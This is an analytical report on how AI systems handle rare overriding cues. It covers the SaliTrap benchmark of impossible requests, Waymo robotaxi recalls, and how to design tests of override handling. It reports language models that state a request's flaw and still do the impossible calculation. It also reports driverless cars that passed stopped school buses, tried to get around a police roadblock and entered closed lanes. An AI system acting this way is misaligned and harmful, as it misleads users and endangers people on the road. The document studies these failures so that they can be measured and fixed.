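One of the two options in the car-wash question is correct, but Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, also tested impossible tasks. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests, each with a hidden flaw and many numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. One request is to work out how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel, given the size of each load, the walking speed and the cost per trip. Another is to work out the change for a shopper who pays for groceries with amusement-park tokens. A correct response identifies the flaw and does not go on to make the plan or do the sum.

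In July 2026, the best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, responded correctly to 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. The top two both came out in April 2026. Neither SaliTrap nor Li and colleagues' benchmarks include a model released after mid-2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

These percentages also don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult items. They tested each candidate request on a pool of four strong models, rewrote it to hide the flaw better if a model spotted it too easily, and kept only requests that produced a failure. Those four models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 in the final test, so the selection put them at a particular disadvantage, although two of them still came first and second.

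GLM-5.1 pointed out the flaw early but did the task anyway in 44.0% of all requests, and Kimi-K2 did so in 42.4%. Wu and colleagues also report that these models complied 86.2% and 81.8% of the time after recognising the flaw, but those figures exclude cases in which a model recognised it and correctly declined. If we include those cases, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 each complied in about 56% of the cases where they mentioned the flaw at any point, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

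As in goal neglect, the model states the fact that should settle the matter but still does the requested calculation. This may partly reflect training to be helpful, because a model can answer an impossible request as if it were hypothetical.

Models also avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers, and this held within each of the four types of flaw. Wu and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula in which each number subtracts a little from the evidence for the flaw, which is weighing in terms of log-odds. But they assumed the formula and did not test it against gating. The comparison is also less controlled than changing only the distance to a car wash, because the requests may differ in more than how many numbers they contain.

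The researchers tested whether four models could identify the action as impossible in cases where they had mentioned the flaw and then complied. When the researchers removed the original task and asked only whether the action was feasible, the models answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases. A reminder that the premise might be impossible also worked well for three of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 60.1% of its earlier responses when the original task remained.

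Wu and colleagues conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. This is plausible for the cases they retested, but each model had already pointed out the flaw once in those cases, so such knowledge was easiest to find there. The result does not show that models also knew better when they never mentioned the flaw. The follow-up questions were also only about impossible actions, so a model that called everything infeasible would have answered them all correctly.

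SaliTrap also lacks matching requests that the model should carry out. When Wu and colleagues told two models to check feasibility first, both scored higher, but without such requests nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from refusing more often.

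## Why did driverless cars pass stopped school buses and enter closed roads?

Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Between September 2025 and November 2026, some of its cars drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and others entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. One tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. In each case, the car should have followed a rarer signal instead of driving as it ordinarily would.

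Waymo must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's recall reports are short and give only the company's account, but they describe how some of the errors arose. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall generally means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

### Moving off while the stop arm was out

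In the United States, other drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped even if the lane ahead is clear.

Waymo's cars often obeyed the veto at first and then abandoned it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the error happened in four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
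2. The software determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It concluded that the car should move to get out of the way.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The cars already had features for making way for priority vehicles, but the errors began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes determined that the car was in the way when the car should have stayed where it was.

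Two exceptions to ordinary driving, stopping for the bus and making way for a priority vehicle, competed here. The software wrongly applied the second and so missed the first, which was the real override. This faulty ranking may have been in the software for a long time without causing trouble, because the old predictions did not trigger it at school buses.

Waymo fixed this by changing the ranking so that making way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for the bus. This is a better fix than improving the predictions alone, because even a better predictor will sometimes be wrong. With the right ranking, those mistakes should no longer make the car pass the stop arm.

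| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that introduced the behaviour |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then proceeds before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate an increase in such events and identify the cause |
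| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring and reported no collisions related to the behaviour. When it announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

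### Did the school-bus fix work?

Cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others, and has not yet determined the cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and why the later incidents happened. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

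Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this reply and specifies that the reply refers to citations involving school buses.

A majority of incidents after the fix does not show that the fix made no difference, because the period after it was much longer. The first known case and the end of the update were 56 days apart, and another 354 days passed before NHTSA opened the query. If incidents had continued at the same daily rate, about 86% of them would have come after the fix. If the fix had cut the rate by 84%, the two periods would have had equal numbers:

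56 × 1 = 354 × 0.16 (approximately)

A majority of incidents after the fix is therefore compatible with a large improvement, no improvement, or a different fault. The calculation assumes that the cars encountered school buses equally often per day in both periods, although the fleet's size and school holidays would affect this. It also assumes that NHTSA was equally likely to learn of incidents in both periods.

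If nearly all the later incidents happened before the end of March, the period after the fix shrinks to 134 days. Equal numbers would then mean the rate had fallen by only 58%. Waymo's statement about citations doesn't settle this, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

Even a large reduction would leave a serious problem. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

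NHTSA opened its first investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. It asked Waymo about cars that passed a bus as it prepared to load or unload, while it was doing so, and as it finished, and about any car that passed while the stop arm was out. These categories could help investigators distinguish cars that responded too late from cars that did not wait long enough. The recalled defect is of the second kind, but some of the other incidents may not be.

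### Driving into road works

Cones and closure signs override the usual evidence that a lane is open, such as painted markings. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars missed such overrides in two ways, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The first events were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. According to the report, the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars handled closures.

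On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Some cars may therefore have recognised the zone and entered it anyway to avoid something else, while others may never have recognised it. Each car may also have made both errors.

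A driverless car should sometimes enter a closed lane to avoid another hazard. If a lorry suddenly swerves into the car's lane, driving between two cones into an empty closed lane may be the safest choice. The software therefore can't treat every cone as an absolute barrier. It has to compare the danger of entering the closed lane with the danger of staying out, and Waymo's report implies that the software sometimes got this comparison wrong.

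Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and began updating the cars on 16 June. The recall covered 3,871 systems and had several parts:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- higher priority for these zones relative to other freeway hazards
- lower speed when the software detects that the car may be in such a zone
- a better response to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones
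- operational changes to keep cars out of planned closures and allow more remote assistance if one enters

Slowing down in a possible construction zone is a sensible response to uncertainty, because a false alarm costs only a short delay.

Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all its cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. But its cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

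These new entries show that the June measures were not enough, but it's unclear which of them fell short. The cars may still have failed to recognize closures in unfamiliar layouts, or they may still have given closures too little priority. Without knowing how far the cars drove or how many closures they encountered, we also can't tell whether they had become better at avoiding closed lanes.

Many of the events came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure. Human drivers make mistakes at closures too, but they are less likely to all make the same one. Shared software also makes a fault easier to correct across the fleet once engineers understand it.

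### Slowing down is not always enough

An earlier recall concerned flooded roads. When a car on a faster road detected a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross, it could slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The car detected the possible flood and slowed down, so the defect was in choosing a strong enough response, not simply in recognizing the hazard. Slowing down can be a good way to gain time while the evidence is uncertain. But a car that keeps moving may still enter the water, so at some point it has to choose between stopping and continuing.

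### Police officers and moving roadblocks

California's highway patrol sometimes slows freeway traffic with a *traffic break*, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This may give workers time to remove debris or deal with an accident, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*.

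In November 2026, a Waymo tried to get around such a roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Rivers reports that three other Waymos had driven into an active construction zone the day before. According to the state, the three cars entered restricted zones near Burlingame on separate occasions (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, 2026).

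A traffic break is harder to interpret than a raised hand because the instruction is in how the patrol car moves. Drivers often have good reason to pass a slow or erratic vehicle, so ordinary driving skills can lead to the wrong response. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the software failed to recognise the override and treated the patrol car only as an obstacle, or recognised the roadblock but gave it too little priority and tried to pass anyway.

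On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Rivers quotes a spokesperson who called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". About a week later, Waymo halted freeway service nationwide.

Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on one. This should prevent more freeway incidents, but it doesn't improve the cars' ability to recognise or obey a closure.

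The second recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car that had stopped for an officer's signal might not stay stopped and might enter the junction without permission, according to a recall notice summarised in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

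This closely resembles the hidden-officer case in the two-state model of how long an override lasts. In that case, a system without memory immediately goes back to following the traffic light when the officer is hidden from view.

It is unclear from the reports whether Waymo's software lacked such a memory. It may have kept track of the officer but predicted that the command would end too soon, or it may have given more weight to some other reason for moving. Recognising the initial signal was not enough to prevent the collision.

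### Which part of the override failed?

The table classifies the errors as far as the published descriptions allow.

| Case | Signal the car should have followed | Phase of the error | Recognition or priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Flashing lights and stop arm | Holding | Priority, after a misleading prediction |
| School buses after the fix | Flashing lights and stop arm | Unclear | Cause under investigation |
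| Flooded lanes | Water on the road | Onset | Response too weak after detection |
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April 2026 | Ramp closure signs | Onset | Recognition |
| Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | Cones closing a lane | Onset | Priority, recognition or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Signs or barriers closing a lane | Onset, then holding | Not disclosed |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Movement of the patrol cars | Onset or holding | Not disclosed |
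| Officer directing traffic | Hand signal to stop | Holding | Initial recognition worked, but the car didn't stay stopped |

In the closed-lane incidents, a car could make two errors, first by entering the lane and then by continuing along it. A car that misses the first cone makes an error when the override begins. If it still drives at speed after passing more cones, workers or machinery, it is also failing to respond while the override remains in force.

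None of the cases is clearly an error at release, in which a car keeps following an override that has ended. This doesn't mean such errors are rare, because a car that waits too long after a school bus has folded its stop arm is much less likely to receive a citation or prompt a recall than one that passes a stopped bus. The public record therefore contains a good deal of information about missed overrides but very little about false ones.

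This imbalance also makes it hard to judge the fixes. Waymo could prevent every early departure from a school bus by making its cars wait for several minutes after the arm had folded. Violations would fall, but the cars would be no better at telling when the override had ended. The feature that caused the school-bus errors was meant to stop cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Regulators would need data on unnecessary waits as well as violations to tell whether an update had improved selectivity.

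### What the filings do not disclose

The recall reports do not specify which parts of Waymo's system were learned from data and which were rules written by engineers. For example, a neural network might predict other road users' intentions, while a written rule might determine whether stopping for a bus takes priority over making way. That priority could also have come from training, or from a planner that scores each possible action.

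It is too early to attribute these incidents to the training bias towards habitual cues. Rare overrides contribute little to the average training loss, which may explain why a system fails to recognise an unusual ramp closure. But the cause could also be that an engineer ranked two rules wrongly. In the school-bus case, the known trigger was a change to the predictions, and Waymo does not report how many school buses were in the training data.

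The reports also omit how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. Twelve citations could be a high failure rate for a few hundred encounters or a low one for hundreds of thousands. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the report gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's.

Counts of known incidents are difficult to compare because some cover citations, some cover violations recorded by schools, and others cover incidents identified by a regulator. One event may also appear in several counts. Waymo linked 12 citations to its original defect, whereas the Austin school district alone documented 19 violations. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, but could not explain the difference.

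The reports also don't include the software's internal estimates at the time. For a car that drove into road works, it would help to know the probability it assigned to a closure, its speed and the other hazards it had detected. A low probability would suggest that the car failed to recognise the closure, while a high one would suggest that it recognised the closure but gave it too little priority. The published descriptions are rarely detailed enough to tell which happened in a particular case.

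### What the overall crash record can show

Waymo's cars have a strong safety record by broader measures. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers. These are the company's own comparisons, but they matter for judging whether the cars make roads safer overall.

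They reveal little about rare overrides, however. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves an override, and that on those miles a robotaxi has ten times the average human rate of injury crashes. If it has 82% fewer crashes than human drivers on every other mile, its overall rate as a share of the human rate is

0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.181

The overall reduction would be 81.9% instead of 82%, so the average would barely reflect a severe weakness in the rare cases. Similarly, missing a reversal in 1 case in 1,000 hardly affects a system's overall accuracy.

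Many missed overrides also cause no crash, so they don't appear in the crash record. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus defect. It pointed out that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people still worked while a car was passing a bus, and a car that wrongly passes a stop arm may indeed still brake for a child. Hogan also doubts that the car at the traffic break would have caused much harm, given how well Waymos avoid collisions.

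A small number of harmless incidents can't establish that the risk of a collision is low. If 12 independent incidents all end without a collision, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level (0.78¹² is about 0.05), though it may be far lower. The incidents may provide even less information than their number suggests, because the cars share software and some events cluster at one location.

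Avoiding collisions also can't replace obeying an override. Police may close a road because of a danger that the car's sensors can't yet detect, such as debris around a bend. A car that passes the roadblock and relies on its own sensors ignores what the police know about the road.

### Can software read an officer's gestures?

Better gesture recognition would help in some of these situations. Software built for this task, such as Li, Gao and Fu's, already labels an officer's current command correctly more than 93% of the time.

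Such a score can overstate the software's reliability when an officer holds traffic for a long time. Li, Gao and Fu's software produces 3.75 updates a second, or 75 during a 20-second hold. At 93.33% accuracy, about five of these would be wrong on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong update would be 99.4%. At 97% accuracy, it would still be about 90%.

Consecutive video frames look similar, so errors tend to cluster and these probabilities are probably too high. Many errors would also be harmless, such as briefly failing to identify any command. But the calculation shows why a car should not move off as soon as one update shows no stop signal.

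General vision-language models could in principle use more of the scene, including the officer's uniform, the damaged cars nearby and the behaviour of other drivers. But a model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog might also report what usually happens at a green light instead of what the officer is ordering. The tests with altered objects didn't include officers, so they don't measure how well the models read gestures.

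A gesture recogniser also solves only part of the car's problem. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. In the first case, the car must identify who has authority. In the second, it has understood a valid command but can't obey it without breaking another restriction.

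Li, Gao and Fu never tested a gesture that contradicted a traffic light, so their results can't show whether a car would stop for an officer at a green light, or stay stopped when a bus passes between the car and the officer.

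## How can a test tell whether a system handles overrides?

A test of whether a car would stop for an officer at a green light has to include both the officer and the green light. Gesture benchmarks usually leave out the light, and records of traffic violations contain little information about cars that responded to a command that nobody gave. A good test covers both missed and false overrides, and distinguishes a failure to recognise the officer from a failure to obey.

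### Building the cases

The tester first writes down which cue takes precedence and what the right action is. The traffic code specifies both when an officer overrides a traffic light, but in other settings the right answer can be less certain than it looks. In their car-wash study, Li and colleagues dropped one scenario because household bleach does work in swimming pools, and another because many jewellers replace watch batteries. A tester who kept such scenarios might mark correct answers as wrong.

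Next, the tester makes pairs of scenes that differ only in the override cue. The same person can make the same gesture in the same place, wearing a police uniform in one scene and ordinary clothes in the other. If the tester instead compares a scene with an officer to one with an empty junction, the car may behave differently only because someone is standing in the road.

One pair is not enough, because the command and the light can each be "stop" or "go". In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used sets of four questions to test how well language models decide when to act. One set asks about two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, and whether to use each one in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, so a model must consider the room to answer them all correctly. The table applies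 this design to the junction, adds cases in which the gesture does not apply, and shows what three faulty rules would do.

| Light | Person in the junction | Right action | Follow only the light | Obey anyone who gestures | Do the opposite of the light if an officer gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Nobody | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Green | Nobody | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red | Officer waves the car on | Go | Stop (wrong) | Go | Go |
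| Green | Officer orders the car to stop | Stop | Go (wrong) | Stop | Stop |
| Red | Officer orders the car to stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go (wrong) |
| Green | Officer waves the car on | Go | Go | Go | Stop (wrong) |
| Red | Officer waves on another lane | Stop | Stop | Go (wrong) | Go (wrong) |
| Red | Off-duty officer waves to a colleague | Stop | Stop | Go (wrong) | Go (wrong) |
| Red | Pedestrian waves to a friend | Stop | Stop | Go (wrong) | Stop |

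The last rule gets both conflicts right, so a test made up only of conflicts and empty junctions would pass it.

The tester then varies the strength of the habitual cue, for example by adding cars waiting at the red light. As in the distance sweeps, the system's answer should not change while the override is in force. This test works only if the correct answer stays the same as the cue gets stronger. Li and colleagues drew no conclusion from one sweep that made a nearby business sound increasingly suitable for repairing a tyre, because the final version, a full-service petrol station with a car care centre, might well repair tyres.

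Cases where the override does not apply should range from easy to hard. DGITM's *Scenario approach applied to interactions with priority vehicles and law enforcement officers* (2022), a French transport ministry guide to testing automated vehicles, suggests a pedestrian who gestures like an officer, which could cause a false override. It also suggests an officer in civilian clothes with an armband, whose orders the car must obey but might miss. *GeoContext* (2026) tests whether vision-language models accept false claims about a location, and measures how often they do so at each distance between the true place and the false one. A tester could similarly grade bystanders by difficulty, from a pedestrian waving on the pavement to a cyclist in a high-visibility jacket waving in the middle of the junction.

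Finally, the tester turns the cases into sequences. One might run as follows:

1. The light is green and nobody is in the junction.
2. An officer steps out and orders the car to stop.
3. The officer lowers both arms but stays in charge.
4. A bus hides the officer for five seconds.
5. The bus moves on. In one version the officer is still there, and in the other the officer has left.

The tester records how long the car takes to respond, whether it moves off during the hold, and how long it waits after the release. The tester has to vary the length of the hold, or a car that always waits 20 seconds could pass. Some sequences should end with a gesture and others with the officer walking away. The French guide describes gestures for stopping a vehicle and for sending it on, but not how the vehicle should respond, so the tester has to add that.

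### Checking recognition separately

A tester cannot tell from a wrong action alone whether the system failed to recognise the officer, so a second measurement is needed, such as the software's log of who was in charge or the model's answer when asked what the officer ordered. The tester should ask this question after the decision, because asking it earlier could draw attention to the officer and change the result.

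*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) scored the answer and the reason separately when it put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one of the prompts, 6 of 20 responses gave the right answer, which was to drive, and 7 mentioned that the car had to be there, but only 2 did both. About 2 would do both by chance if the answer and the reason were unrelated, so these results show no sign that mentioning the reason helped. But 20 responses are very few, and the scoring searched for set phrases, which could miss a reason put in other words.

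Poor recognition can also make a test of priority meaningless. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) measured how well such models classified traffic gestures. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and equal 1 for a perfect classifier, were between 0.14 and 0.39, against 0.70 for the expert baseline. Newer models may do better, but a model that cannot recognise the gesture will fail the junction test whatever priority it gives to officers. The tester should therefore judge priority on the cases where the system recognised the command.

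### Sensitivity and bias

Selectivity combines hits and false overrides in one number. *Signal detection theory*, which comes from research on perception, uses the rates of both to measure separately how well a system can tell whether an override applies and how readily it overrides in general. The *hit rate*, H, is how often the system overrides when the override applies, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is how often it overrides when the override does not apply.

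The theory assumes that each case gives the system some amount of evidence for an override. The amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for real overrides and one for everything else, and the system acts when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. *Bias*, or the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. As Dong and colleagues give the formulas,

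d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means that the system is reluctant to act, and a negative c means that it acts readily.

Dong and colleagues show why the distinction matters with two models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, so it needs to use it more often. Phi needs to use it less, because it used the tool in most cases, including many where it should not have.

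The same formulas can be applied to two models from Li and colleagues' matched pairs:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Selectivity | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.41 + 0.50 = 1.90 | −½ × (1.41 − 0.50) = −0.45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.84 + 0.28 = 1.12 | −½ × (0.84 − 0.28) = −0.28 |

GPT-5.4 is better at telling the cases apart, but it is also more biased towards the override's action. If it kept its sensitivity of 1.90 and moved its threshold to the midpoint, its hit rate would be 83%, its false-alarm rate 17% and its selectivity 0.66. Removing the bias would therefore raise selectivity by only 0.05, and the rate of missed overrides would rise from 8% to 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

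These figures are only illustrative because the rates are averages over 100 different scenarios. Suppose a model has rates of 0.99 and 0.01 in half the scenarios and 0.5 and 0.5 in the rest. Its sensitivity is 4.65 in the first half and zero in the second, so the average is 2.33. The pooled rates are 0.745 and 0.255, which give a sensitivity of only 1.32.

Perfect scores cause another problem, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used it when every model had a hit rate of 1, and cautions that the differences in d′ between models then reflected only false alarms. The corrected d′ also depends on the number of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 had a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.184 on the matched pairs. Its corrected d′ is about 4.1 with 700 answers of each kind, but would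 be about 3.5 with 100 of each kind.

The two curves may also differ in width, for instance if real officers vary more in appearance than bystanders do. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a measure that allows for this, but it requires the ratio of the widths. The tester can't calculate that ratio from a single pair of rates, and so also needs confidence ratings.

Some apparent bias comes from how the question is worded. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise and, in other versions, whether it was a mistake. For four models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a tendency to answer "No". In the study of chat messages, Laubrock instead changed the order of the answers and the stated share of AI-written texts. If the theory fits, both changes can shift the bias but should not affect sensitivity. At the junction, a tester could similarly tell the system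 that police often direct traffic in the area.

A model's confidence can also show whether it responded to a difference that did not change its choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the override's action in both versions of 19 scenarios. It probably ignored the difference between the versions if it was equally confident in both. If it was less confident when the override did not apply, it responded to the difference, but its threshold for choosing that action was too low.

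### The worst group

*Worst-group accuracy* is a system's lowest accuracy on any group of cases the tester defined in advance. In the junction example, each row of the table of cases could be a group. A system that always follows the light would then score zero, however rare overrides are, and so would a system that obeys everyone who waves.

Comparing systems by their score on their weakest kind of condition can reverse their overall ranking. On Li and colleagues' broader benchmark, HOB, Llama 4 Scout was right in 80.8% of cases with a hidden condition and Qwen3-32B in 78.3%. But on conditions that require an object to be present, the hardest kind for both, Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% and Qwen3-32B 54.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 90.9% and did worst on missing steps and closed time windows, at 76.7%. An engineer would therefore need to fix a different problem in Gemini than in the other two.

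Small groups make the lowest score misleadingly low. If a system has a true accuracy of 90% in each of ten groups of 20 cases, the lowest score will typically be about 80% by chance alone. The lowest score also depends on how the cases are grouped. If officers on foot and officers beside a patrol car are scored as one group, their combined score can hide a weakness in handling one of them.

### How many cases are enough?

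If a system misses a fraction p of overrides and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 299. A system therefore has to handle about 300 override cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have seen no complications in n operations estimate the upper limit on the risk as 3/n, provided that n is above 30.

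Testers stage conflicts because waiting for them to occur naturally can take too many cases. If overrides occur once in 1,000 cases, collecting 300 of them takes about 300,000 ordinary cases. A single error raises the number of overrides required from 300 to 473, and showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 overrides, or three million ordinary cases.

Testing a system on new scenarios is more informative than repeating the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed no overrides in about 700 answers, which would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 0.4% if the answers were independent. But it answered each of 100 scenarios seven times, and a model tends to answer the same scenario in the same way. Counting scenarios instead of answers gives an upper limit of about 3%.

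Ordinary driving is much more informative about false overrides, because one could happen in nearly every case. If a car made none in 300,000 cases, the rate would be below about 1 in 100,000. The tester would still have to stage cases with the most confusing bystanders, since few ordinary junctions have them.

### The case against staging

Egon Brunswik, who developed the lens model, objected to experiments that separate cues artificially. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, combining every value of one cue equally often with every value of another removes the natural links between cues and may create combinations that never occur. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) called for *representative design*, in which researchers sample situations from the environment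 where people live. In a 1944 study, for example, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, interrupted her at random moments and asked her to judge the size of whatever object she was looking at, in 180 situations altogether.

Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, describes what Brunswik called a double standard, in which psychologists took care to sample many people but generalised from one or two situations. A study that tests 40 driving systems at one junction has the same weakness.

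Critics objected that sampling situations is impractical, or that an experiment need only test a hypothesis under the conditions the hypothesis requires. Hammond thought technology would make sampling practical, because recordings and simulations can reproduce a working environment. The second objection is stronger when a researcher wants to know whether a model gates cues or weighs them, because an artificial case can settle that. But a regulator wants to know what cars will do on real roads, so the choice of cases matters.

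There is some evidence that using artificial cases changes the results. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which 20 students judged whether a car could safely cross a junction in constructed cases. The researchers also recorded 2,350 left turns at real junctions. Some of the results agreed, but the students and the drivers seemed to weight and combine the cues differently. Dhami and colleagues found nine such comparisons, six of which reported differences between artificial and natural cases. Some of the differences may be statistical. For instance, livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 cues when judging pigs described on paper and fewer than 3 when judging photographs, but there were only eight photographs, too few to detect the influence of many cues.

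Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) asked people which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. When the researchers chose pairs of German cities at random, people were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident on average. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time but 66.7% confident. The researchers argued that such sets contain too many questions on which a usually good cue misleads. A staged test of overrides deliberately selects cases like these, so it would make a driver with reasonable confidence in traffic lights look overconfident.

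Brunswik's objection covers both tests that use improbable cases too often and tests that use cases that do not exist. Reweighting the results can correct the first fault if the tester knows how often overrides occur, but not the second. Officers really do wave drivers through red lights, so the conflict itself is natural, but the rest of the test scene may not be. Real officers often work beside patrol cars, cones and damaged vehicles, and other drivers may already be obeying them. A car might therefore miss an officer inserted into an otherwise ordinary junction but respond correctly on the road. However, a car that has learned to recognise patrol cars instead of officers would do well in most natural cases and fail when an officer arrives on foot.

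A tester therefore needs controlled pairs to find out which cue the system uses, and recorded or realistic scenes to estimate how often it fails. Brunswik accepted that such hybrid designs were often desirable, and in one study he left out the unrealistic faces that a full set of combinations would have included. But Dhami and colleagues found 33 studies in his tradition that built cases by crossing cues, and none removed the unrealistic cases.

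DGITM's *What is the contribution of lists of functional scenarios?* (2024) suggests that the regulator list representative families of scenarios and the manufacturer identify the most severe cases in each. A safe response to the most severe cases is then supposed to guarantee a safe response to the easier ones. This is doubtful for overrides, because making a car less likely to miss a real override can make it more likely to obey a false one. A car that responds to the faintest sign of an officer would pass the hardest test of missed overrides but might still obey a pedestrian in broad daylight. The document also warns that passing a finite list of scenarios does not prove that a vehicle is safe.

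### Faulty items and graders

Even a well-designed test can contain poorly matched pairs. Li and colleagues audited 100 HOB pairs, and only four met their standard for a minimal change, which requires the two texts to be at least 80% similar and to differ in length by no more than two words. The average difference in length was 10.2 words, so when a model changes its answer between two versions, something other than the hidden condition may have caused the change.

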